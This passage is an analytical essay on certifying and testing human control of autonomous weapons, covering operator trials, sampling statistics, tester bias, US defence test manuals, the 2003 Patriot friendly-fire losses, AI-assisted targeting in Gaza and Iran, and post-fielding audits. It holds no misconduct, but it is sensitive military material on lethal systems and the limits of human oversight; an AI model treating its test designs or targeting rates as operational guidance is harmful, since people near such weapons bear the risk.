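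This seems right for a commander who knows what the weapon will do within those limits, but it doesn't follow for one who knows only that the weapon has a certificate. If the ground robot kills the surveyor, that commander and the certifiers could each blame the other. A certificate should therefore name the people who issued it and state the conditions it covers, the error rates they found and the mistakes they know about. The commander must then confirm that the mission fits those conditions.

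Heller thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to too high a standard on accountability. He argues that a gap in accountability is a reason to ban these weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists when soldiers fight without them. That comparison is fair when deciding whether to ban all such weapons, but makers and armies should still close any gap they could close with a better certificate.

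### Situations nobody certified for

No certificate can cover every situation in a war, and the lawyer Marta Bo objects that accuracy in tests may not carry over to new ones. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the same is true of soldiers. Armies can't train them for every situation or make them feel a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine can practise without rest and feels no fear. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state has shown that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He expects weapons to meet this standard relatively soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. So even on his view, the ground robot couldn't patrol the surveyor's street alone any time soon.

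The evidence for such a comparison has to come from a setting like the one where the machine would be used. Schwarz and Renic point out that Heller supported his confidence in machine recognition with a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy and a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how well a machine would perform in a street after an air strike.

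*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) holds that a human must still be responsible when a situation falls outside a system's scope. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) gives a reason to want a person there, namely that people have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. Heller could fairly ask for evidence that tired operators exercise this judgment.

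Differences between operators can be useful in an unforeseen situation. Suppose every copy of a certified robot mistakes a new kind of stretcher for a rocket launcher. If each of ten operators has an independent 20% chance of noticing the mistake the first time they see it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This helps the others only if the operator who notices can report the mistake at once and someone has the authority to stop every copy of the robot from attacking until engineers have examined the report.

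## How can human control be tested before a robot is used?

The example specification requires 95% of the ground robot's operators to each stop at least 90% of its wrong proposals in time. To test this, testers have to have typical operators control the robot, let it make wrong proposals, and count how many each operator stops in time. The documents that Richard and colleagues reviewed did not cover experiments of this kind, but the steps are fairly clear.

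Testers should write down the pass mark and the method of analysis before the first trial, because once they have seen the results, they can nearly always find some standard that the robot meets.

### Setting up the trials

Testers choose operators from the population named in the specification, ideally at random from several units. Here that population is infantry corporals and sergeants who have passed the qualifying test. Researchers often use whoever is available instead. *Smooth Operator* (2026), a study in which people controlled a robotic hand by moving their own, had 18 participants. Most were complete novices, and three had co-written the paper.

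Participants in the robotic hand study could move the hand freely for two minutes but did not practise the tasks, because the researchers wanted to know how well each control method worked without preparation. Operators testing the ground robot need the same 40 hours of training that the army will give them, from the army's own instructors. If an engineer also warns them about tripods, the test no longer represents what will happen in the field.

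Testers then need known mistakes that they can insert at chosen moments. The best source is the record of the robot's earlier trials. If the robot labelled a tripod as a rifle, testers can replay the scene with the same outline, label and confidence score. Invented mistakes may be too easy to spot because a real classifier might never make them. The set should also include faults outside the camera image, such as a map that shows the robot inside the permitted area after it has left.

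A realistic rate of mistakes is harder to achieve. If the robot makes a proposal every two minutes and 2% of its proposals are wrong, an operator sees 120 proposals in a four-hour shift, of which two or three are wrong. To see how one operator handles 20 wrong proposals, testers need more than eight shifts. They could make a third of the proposals wrong and finish in two hours, but such frequent mistakes would probably keep the operator unrealistically alert. One compromise is to test most operators at the realistic rate and a smaller group at both rates. The difference within the smaller group shows how much the quick test overstates how well operators catch mistakes.

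Testers also have to make the work as hard as it will be in use. The operator should supervise the other two robots on patrol, monitor a radio that sometimes carries important news, and work over a link with the delays that engineers have measured in the field. Testers should schedule some of the robot's mistakes for the first hour of the shift and some for the fourth, by day and at night.

Testers can easily miss fatigue in such a design, because operators also improve with practice and may do as well in the fourth hour as in the first despite being tired. To separate the effects of fatigue and practice, testers can have half of the operators start fresh and the other half start after a day's work. When they compare several displays, they should also vary the order, so that no display benefits from always coming last. *Smooth Operator* varied the order of its control methods for this reason.

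### What to count

The easiest thing to record is how often operators approve the robot's proposals, but this number says almost nothing about control. Here are two operators who each see 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right proposals refused | 0 of 980 | 20 of 980 |

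An army that saw only the approval rates might conclude that both operators rely on the robot sensibly and intervene now and then. Testers therefore have to know which proposals were wrong, which is the main reason for inserting the mistakes themselves. They need at least four measures:

- **Errors caught:** the share of wrong proposals that the operator stopped before the robot fired.
- **Sound advice refused:** the share of right proposals that the operator rejected or let lapse.
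- **Time to intervene:** the time from the moment the mistake was visible on the screen to the moment the gun was safe.
- **Predictions:** how often the operator can say what the robot will do next.

Testers should report the share of all wrong proposals that the operator stopped within the time available, counting those nobody stopped as failures. An average intervention time is misleading on its own because it leaves out the proposals the operator missed. Suppose an operator has twelve seconds to stop each wrong proposal, stops half of them after an average of six seconds, and doesn't notice the rest. Testers who average only the recorded times will report six seconds, well within the limit, even though half of the wrong proposals went through.

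It also helps to record when the operator first doubted a proposal, for instance from a remark on the radio or a request for a closer picture. If operators notice mistakes but stop them too late, the makers can lengthen the time operators have to step in. If operators never notice the mistakes, more time won't help much, and the makers should look at the display.

To measure how well an operator predicts the robot's behavior, testers can pause a simulated patrol and ask what the robot is about to do. A high overall score may mean little, because if the robot drives past 98 of every 100 people, an operator who always answers "it will drive past" is right 98% of the time. Testers should therefore score answers separately for scenes in which the robot does something else, especially those in which it goes wrong. They should also ask these questions in separate trials, because a pause gives the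 operator extra time to think and a hint that something is about to happen.

### Why testers have to sample operators

If 300 trials come from only 20 people, testers can't treat them as 300 independent pieces of evidence. An operator who misses one tripod is more likely to miss the next, so a second trial with that operator adds less information than a trial with somebody new. *Smooth Operator* reports that its operators learnt and grew tired as they went, so successive trials by one person weren't independent. The researchers used statistical models that allow for this, and they criticise earlier studies in their field for using very few operators.

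Statisticians describe the similarity between one person's trials by a correlation r. Score each trial 1 if the operator stopped the mistake and 0 if not, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. If each operator does m trials, that operator's total has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², since every pair of trials varies together to some extent. For N trials by all operators together, the variance of the average score is therefore

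(σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent trials would give:

effective trials = N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If r is 0, all the trials count. If r is 1, each operator always does the same thing, and 20 operators provide only 20 effective trials however often testers repeat the test. With r = 0.3, the 300 trials are worth this much (the last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error if operators stopped 90% of the mistakes):

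| Operators | Trials each | Effective trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 58 | ± 7.7 points |
| 60 | 5 | 136 | ± 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 188 | ± 4.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ± 3.4 points |

Running more trials with the same people adds little. If the 20 operators did 150 trials each (3,000 in all), the effective number of trials would rise only from 58 to about 66. It could never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many trials they did.

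A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. When scores are 0 or 1, the correlation r is the variance of the operators' true success rates divided by the variance of a single score. In the mixed group described earlier, four-fifths of operators stopped 98% of wrong proposals and one-fifth stopped 58%, for an average of 90%. The variance of those rates is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32², or about 0.026, and the variance of a single score is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so r is about 0.28. Operators who share an instructor may also perform similarly, which is a reason to draw them from several units.

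The calculation applies to the average, but the specification concerns the share of operators who succeed. To test that share, each operator counts as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators meet the standard, testers need to test 59 operators with no failures, or 93 with at most one failure if they decide in advance to allow it.

Tests also have to judge each operator correctly, which takes many trials per person. An operator who really stops 90% of wrong proposals will fall short of 18 out of 20 in about a third of tests by chance. One who really stops only 80% will reach 18 in about a fifth of them. Showing 59 operators 20 wrong proposals each at the realistic rate takes nearly 500 four-hour shifts. A developer could reasonably object that this costs too much, but should then make a weaker claim about the operators or improve the robot until less depends on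 them.

When the same operators try two displays, the differences between people largely cancel out, so a study of as few as 20 operators may show convincingly that one display is better. It will still give only a rough idea of how often operators in general would stop the robot's mistakes with either display.

### The person running the trial

Results can also depend on who conducts the test. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined this in *RoboChallenge* while building a public service for testing the software that controls robot arms. They had seen a measured success rate go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and software.

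Yakefu and colleagues gave two tasks to three kinds of tester, who set out the objects before each run. Experienced testers, who had collected the software's training data, tried to arrange the objects as they had been during collection. Newcomers had only read the instructions. The software's developers got the best results. Their placement of the objects looked random, but they had noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept returning to those positions. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect". The newcomers' results were the least stable because they sometimes chose a good or bad position by accident.

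The comparison used robot arms at a table, not military robots, and covered only two tasks. A joint test gives the person running it more ways to influence the result. An engineer who wants the ground robot to pass may ask the actor playing the surveyor to stand against a white wall, where any operator would recognise the tripod. Even an honest engineer who knows that the next proposal is wrong may stop chatting just before it appears, and the operator may take the silence as a warning.

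Yakefu and colleagues found that results became more stable when they laid a reference photograph over the live camera picture and had the tester move the objects until the two matched. For comparing programs, they propose that the computer pick one at random after the tester has prepared the scene, without showing the tester which it is. Testers of the ground robot could similarly draw the positions, times and order of the mistakes at random beforehand, and keep them from the people who talk to the operators and score the recordings. Only a safety officer would have the full list. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may tune their software to fixed scenes, so an army should keep the scenes secret and replace them from time to time.

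### What testers do in practice

American testers have official instructions that cover some of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to conduct operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Among other things, testers must evaluate:

- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope;
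- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react so as to prevent unintended outcomes;
- how often the system does its tasks correctly, and how often it does something unintended;
- the instructions and resources that users receive.

The first two items come close to the measures of prediction and errors caught. This improves on the directive, whose section on testing doesn't mention operators. The manual also has testers keep their test data separate from the developers' data, which guards against the kind of tuning that worried Yakefu and colleagues.

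The Department of Defense manual doesn't specify a pass mark or how many operators to test. It lists response time and workload, but defines them as how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle, rather than as measures of the operator. Elsewhere it does call for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. A programme could apparently satisfy the manual by testing six experts and reporting that they recognised unexpected behaviour. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

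The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on testing during development. It recommends more than questionnaires about users' opinions, and suggests measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. The tests should depend on the human role. With a person in the loop, testers focus on whether the interface lets that person make an informed decision. With a person on the loop, they examine whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. The ground robot would therefore need a different test if its makers changed the setting that lets it fire unless the operator objects.

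The guidebook calls the department's models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also acknowledges that its methods assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress. Because technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out, a good classifier score is a poor substitute for a test with operators.

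NATO's science organisation released a report on human control in January, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for a NATO symposium, builds on four years of work by a NATO research group. The group explored what human control means and what solutions there might be, and concluded that control is part of a complex system of people and technology rather than a simple attribute, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. This conclusion supports testing the robot and operator together, but it doesn't measure how well any operator controls any robot. NATO's summary of the symposium listed robust evaluation metrics for meaningful human control among the things researchers needed to develop.

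In *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021), Trusilo and Burri assess four prototypes that they observed in July 2020 during an exercise at a training site for rescue teams: a four-legged robot called ANYmal that searches tunnels, a drone that catches other drones with a net gun, a 13-tonne excavator that digs trenches by itself, and a small helicopter that looks for radioactive material inside buildings.

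Trusilo and Burri used a method from *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017). Assessors first check that the machine is a robot and is autonomous enough to need assessment. They then consider 29 criteria, or 37 if its makers designed it to cause harm, which was true only of the drone with the net gun. They judge how relevant each criterion is to the machine and give it a colour, with red for a clear problem. Trusilo and Burri based these judgements on what they saw and on long interviews with the leaders of the four development teams.

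ANYmal's team hadn't encrypted the robot's radio link because they had built the robot for a competition where an attack was unlikely. The robot got a red rating for misuse because nothing in its design would stop an army from using it to hunt for enemy fighters underground. None of the four teams had prioritized cybersecurity or how their robots would look to the people they approached, such as someone trapped in the dark who had never seen a robot. The developers were mostly counting on governments to set the legal limits.

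No operator in this study had to catch a robot's mistake, so the ratings can't show whether anyone could. The ratings also depend on what the team leaders thought to mention, as Trusilo and Burri accept. They think the discussions may have been more useful than the table of colours. An assessment like theirs would be a good way to prepare a joint test, because it helps testers decide which faults to insert. For example, testers who heard about the unencrypted link would want to see what operators do when someone feeds them a false position.

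### What simulation can and can't show

Testers can run most of the trials in a simulator, where real operators supervise a virtual robot. Every operator can face the same robot mistake under the same conditions, and nobody gets hurt if the operator misses it. Testers can also stage events that are too rare or dangerous to arrange on a test range, and pause the simulation to ask operators what they expect the robot to do next. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the robot's actual software in the simulation where possible, so that operators see mistakes the real robot would make.

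However, it also says that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it. A simulation leaves things out, and people who rely on it too much may be surprised by the real world. Operators know that the people on the screen don't exist. A simulated street may also be tidier than a real one, so operators recognise the tripod sooner, and the simulated radio may fail in a regular way that they soon learn.

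Testers can find out how much this matters by repeating some of the scenes with the physical robot and comparing the results. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. In the earlier example, operators took 11 seconds on average to stop an attack, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and missed a 12-second window in 31% of cases. Suppose those results came from the simulator, and live trials gave the same average but a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Operators in the live trials would miss the window in 40% of cases, and comparing only the averages wouldn't reveal the difference.

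Some simulations replace the operator with a computer model of one. These can help estimate workload before anyone has built the robot. But if a programmer assumes that the simulated operator notices 90% of mistakes, the simulation can't provide evidence that a real operator does.

Live trials with actors and a disabled gun are closer to real use. They can test how operators cope with the video, radio and tiredness of a real night shift, but they can't recreate the fear of dying, and it would be wrong to try.

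### What testers owe the soldiers who take part

Soldiers can't always freely refuse to take part in a robot test. If a captain asks for volunteers, a corporal may suspect that saying no will affect the next promotion. American rules for research on people address this. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements* bars supervisors and officers in the chain of command from the sessions where researchers recruit soldiers and obtain their consent. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance Additional DoD Obligations* (2022) adds that officers may not influence their subordinates' decisions. It also describes a research monitor, who can stop a study or remove people from it.

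These rules don't cover activities that meet the legal definition of operational test and evaluation. Such activities don't count as research on human subjects, according to Michigan State University and WCG (2020), a company that reviews research for ethical problems. Researchers need corporals' consent to study how they supervise a robot in a laboratory, but if the army runs much the same trials as an operational test, a commander can presumably order the corporals to take part, as in any other exercise.

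The exception is justified because volunteers aren't typical operators, and in the West Point experiment fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. If all the strong operators in the mixed group volunteer but only half of the weak ones do, the average share of wrong proposals that operators stop rises from 90% to about 94%. The robot then looks safer than it is, which puts civilians near it at risk.

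A soldier kept awake all night for a test is just as tired however the exercise is legally classified. Even where the army may order soldiers to take part, it would therefore be reasonable to keep the other protections: an independent monitor, a right to stop for anyone in distress, and a promise that individual scores won't reach the soldier's commander. Confidentiality also improves the evidence, because operators who think their careers depend on the result will be more careful than usual. But it makes it harder to deal with an operator who turns out to be dangerously bad, so testers should decide how to handle such cases before the trials and tell the participants. The simplest answer is to leave them to the separate qualifying test, which participants know has consequences.

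Inserting mistakes involves some deception, because the robot seems to propose a genuine attack when testers have planned the error. Testers can tell operators in advance that the robot makes mistakes and that some will be deliberate, without saying which or when. This might make operators more alert, but probably not enough to ruin the test. In the drone simulation described earlier, the robot told participants that it was fallible, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Testers should never let an operator believe that a simulated death is real. Afterwards, they should go through the mistakes with each operator and explain how often the real robot makes them. Otherwise, someone who has seen 20 inserted errors in two hours may return to their unit and reject the robot's sound advice.

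Physical danger is greatest in the live trials, because an actor stands in front of a heavy machine while testers try to make its software go wrong. CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules to autonomous systems, partly because the risk to human lives differs from that of traditional crewed systems. That is sensible for a drone over an empty range but does little to protect the actor. For these trials, testers should remove the ammunition and physically disconnect the firing mechanism, since a software lock could fail along with the rest of the software. The safety officer also needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the operator's link.

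Pennington Biomedical's *Research Funded by the Department of Defense* (2021) explains that, under the research rules, reviewers deciding whether a study poses only minimal risk are not allowed to measure it against the dangers a soldier faces in a combat zone. A study therefore doesn't count as minimal risk just because soldiers accept far worse risks at work.

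## What does war change that tests do not show?

No army can test a robot in the future war where it will be used. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, had been in service for 19 years when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. American crews fired at eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. All three people aboard the two aircraft died.

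### Two friendly aircraft

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. This crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

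The British inquiry found several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The crew had learnt to react quickly and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
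- The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Allied aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery hadn't loaded it.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command nevertheless found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had a minute to refuse, five times as long as the ground robot's operator had to save the surveyor, but almost no information on which to base a refusal.

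After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own sensor and found the F/A-18.

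An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, thinks this was unfair because the evidence for aborting looked clear only afterwards and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a similar example. The US Navy initially blamed the crew after the USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

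### What the Army already knew

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army initially told crews not to use the mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles moved too fast for people to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper.

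A series of operational tests had also shown that the Patriot misclassified what it tracked, but this information didn't reach the crews' training or procedures, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Crews practised routines instead of difficult judgements. The Army's inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

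What the war changed was the proportion of friends to enemies. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights and only nine missile engagements. It concluded that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of all engagements. To exclude a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 61,000 trials without a failure. (This is only a rough comparison, since some flights passed several batteries and others passed none.)

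Testers could have exposed most of these failures before the war if they had checked the right requirement:

| What went wrong | Requirement that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The computer took an aircraft for a missile | The criteria fit only real threats, in trials with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft |
| The crew believed the symbol | Operators stop a stated share of the false targets that testers insert |
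| The battery lacked communications and a set of codes | The system warns that it is outside its operating envelope and restricts its own fire |
| The Tornado's transponder failed silently | Every failure triggers a warning to the people who depend on the device |
| Interference produced a false missile | Testers reproduce the interference expected in the field |
| "Ready" launched an interceptor | Operators can predict what each command will make the system do |
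| Crews didn't know about the misclassifications | Operators and commanders learn every mistake that testers find |

Some problems could have been found without new tests. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted transponders had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them.

### When jamming cuts the link

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Drone makers have responded with software that can finish an attack without the operator. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software steers the drone toward it after the signal fails. The survey by Wood, Robbins and colleagues covers this use of AI.

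Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from a truck. For the last 20 seconds, nobody can call it off. It is semi-autonomous under the American definitions because a person selected the target. But if the truck drives behind a house and a bus comes out the other side, the software may lock on to the bus, in which case the drone has in effect selected a target that no person chose.

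Testers have to try the software with targets that disappear, turn or pass similar vehicles, and count how often it switches targets. They also have to assume that the operator can no longer intervene after the point where the link is expected to fail. Expecting that failure may change how operators behave. An operator who expects to lose the picture 500 metres from the target has to choose it from further away, where a bus and a truck look more alike. In a test where the link never fails, the same operator would get a much clearer view.

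### More targets than people can check

Programs that only nominate targets for people to attack aren't autonomous weapon systems, but they can produce proposals faster than people can check them.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told them that reviewers typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly confirming that the target was male, although the program was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts make independent checks. If the officers' account is true, the problem was what reviewers checked as well as how little time they spent, since confirming that someone is a man doesn't show that he is a fighter.

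A shortage of time follows easily from the numbers. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have 4,800 minutes between them:

| Proposals a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 240 | 20 minutes |
| 2,400 | 2 minutes |
| 14,400 | 20 seconds |

In all three rows, an army can keep its promise that a person approves every target. But a test at the rate in the first row would show almost nothing about performance at the rate in the last. The specification therefore needs a maximum number of proposals per reviewer, and the software should hold back any proposals above that limit.

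The American war with Iran raised the same worry. In February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the public evidence supports some claims about the war much better than others:

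| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI tools to sift data | The head of US Central Command confirmed it |
| These tools flagged potential targets | Several unnamed sources told CNN |
| American forces hit the school by mistake | The New York Times reported this as a preliminary finding by Pentagon investigators |
| AI identified the school as a target | Members of Congress asked whether it had; this was a question, not a finding |

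The first, third and fourth rows come from Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), and the second comes from Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026). The New York Times also reported that the school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base, which American forces were attacking. If so, a person or a system may have relied on old information, and a reviewer who checked the strike only against the same records wouldn't have noticed. Whether or not AI had any part in this strike, the software should show how old its information is.

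Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI doesn't make lethal decisions. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Hegseth's statement could therefore be true even if the people deciding had no realistic chance of finding a mistake. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces are also using AI in decisions about weighing the expected harm to civilians, which a reviewer can't settle by looking at a picture.

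At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed witnesses from research institutes and human rights groups. The hearing was about military AI in general, not the school strike, so their warnings don't establish what caused the strike. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what Congress should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

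### New crews and new procedures

War can also leave a weapon with less well-trained operators, because an army that loses operators, or needs more of them, has a strong reason to shorten their training. Peacetime routine can have a similar effect. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still moved Patriot crews on before they became truly proficient, and that it hadn't substantially lengthened their training since 2003.

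Suppose an operator needs nine months to become proficient. If operators change jobs after 18 months, half of those on duty at any time are still learning, and if they change after 12 months, three-quarters are. Testers who recruit only proficient operators will overestimate how many of the robot's mistakes a typical unit stops. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

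Units in the field also change how they use their equipment. Hawley thinks they often have to, because developers don't anticipate every problem. Putting the Patriot's launchers on standby was a reasonable precaution, but it changed the meaning of "ready", and no test before the war could have included it. A short drill might have revealed the danger by putting a battery in automatic mode in a simulator, inserting a false missile and asking the tactical director what the "ready" order would do.

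Checking a change to the software can take months. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in 2013 that a user test of one new version of the Patriot missile system's software had begun in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second round of repeat tests. A unit whose robot starts failing to spot disguised vehicles won't want to wait eight months for a correction. The unit may reasonably install one before such testing is finished, but the old test results will then no longer describe the robot it is using.

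### Should command replace close control?

Hepworth and colleagues conclude from conditions like these that close control is unworkable. A robot that needs constant supervision also needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack. It can also act no faster than its supervisor, so the army loses the speed it wanted. Hepworth and colleagues propose that commanders treat robots somewhat as many Western armies say they treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the desired result and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that result. Armies call this mission command, and the paper calls its version for robots "meaningful human command".

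One example is an imaginary unarmed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. The commander chooses a route partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

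Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the ambulance exceeded a limit because it couldn't reach the person who had set it. Suppose the armed ground robot must ask before firing within 100 metres of an occupied house. It finds an enemy vehicle 80 metres from one, and its link fails. If it handles the lost link as the ambulance did, it fires. The limit would then protect the people in the house only while the robot could reach its commander, who could have protected them anyway.

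This is an example of a more general objection, that orders given in advance can't cover events nobody foresaw. The Tornado's crew died in much this way. The Patriot crew obeyed rules of engagement that had authorised self-defence in advance, but the rules didn't adequately cover a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile and couldn't identify itself.

Human subordinates face surprises too, which is why good commanders who use mission command explain their purpose instead of listing every action. A soldier can work out from that purpose that the commander wouldn't want an occupied house hit. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines don't understand in this way. They propose a working model of the commander's intent instead, although they say that researchers haven't yet defined or measured a machine's understanding. They also try to shape the robot's choices through constraints, without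 trying to predict everything it will do. That is a serious weakness for a weapon, because it's unfair to hold commanders responsible for attacks they couldn't foresee.

The advance control directives that Devitt proposes would at least make the orders more careful. In the simulations used to prepare them, developers would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people could follow their decisions at a human pace. The simulations could reveal many surprises, but only in situations that somebody thought to simulate. Devitt accepts that a directive may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

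The medical model for these directives is also limited because a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a weapon's concerns other people's lives. When a patient's directive doesn't cover the situation, a doctor or relative can interpret it, but nobody can do this for a robot without a communications link.

Command seems workable for a weapon if its orders include a default for cases they don't otherwise cover. The ground robot should hold fire by default, and its permission to attack should lapse after a set time without contact. Soldiers may die because the robot holds fire, so the commander has to accept that risk before sending it. A missile-defence system may need to fire by default, since the incoming missile could land while the system waits for an answer. It then needs much tighter limits elsewhere, such as the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the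 Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot incidents.

### What has to continue after fielding

Because tests can't anticipate all this, the army has to keep collecting evidence while it uses the robot. For every proposal, the robot should record its settings and software version, what its sensors detected, what the operator saw and did, how long the operator took, and whether the link was working. The army should also record near misses. If it had investigated the near misses reported in 1991, it might have questioned the Patriot's automatic mode before anyone died.

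Refusals and overrides need particular attention, but a raw count is easy to misread. If 2% of the ground robot's proposals were wrong in testing and operators stopped 90% of those, the same rates in the field would lead operators to stop about 18 wrong proposals in every 1,000. The chance of seeing six or fewer refusals of any kind would then be about one in a thousand. If a unit's records show only six, either the robot has probably become more accurate or the operators have stopped checking.

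A separate team can find out which by re-examining a random sample of approved proposals, with more time and information than the operators had. If the robot still makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 proposals and operators stop only six, a sample of 300 approvals will contain about four wrong ones. If the robot has improved and the operators are still alert, the sample will probably contain none. The team should also see some refused proposals, without being told which ones were refused, so that it doesn't simply defer to the operators. In war, the team won't always be able to establish who the picture showed, and it should count those cases separately, not as correct.

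The army should also fix in advance when old test evidence expires, because a unit that depends on the robot will be tempted to decide that each change is minor. For the ground robot, the conditions might be:

| Change | What expires |
|---|---|
| Retrained image software | Error rates, and the tests with operators that used the old mistakes |
| A new place, or a different mix of civilians and enemies | The expected share of wrong proposals |
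| A shorter course, or less experienced operators | The share of operators who stop enough mistakes |
| Missing equipment, or a new procedure | Results that depended on the old arrangement |
| Refusals outside the expected range | The claim that operators are supervising effectively, until the audit is finished |
| A newly discovered enemy trick | Every result for the function it affects |
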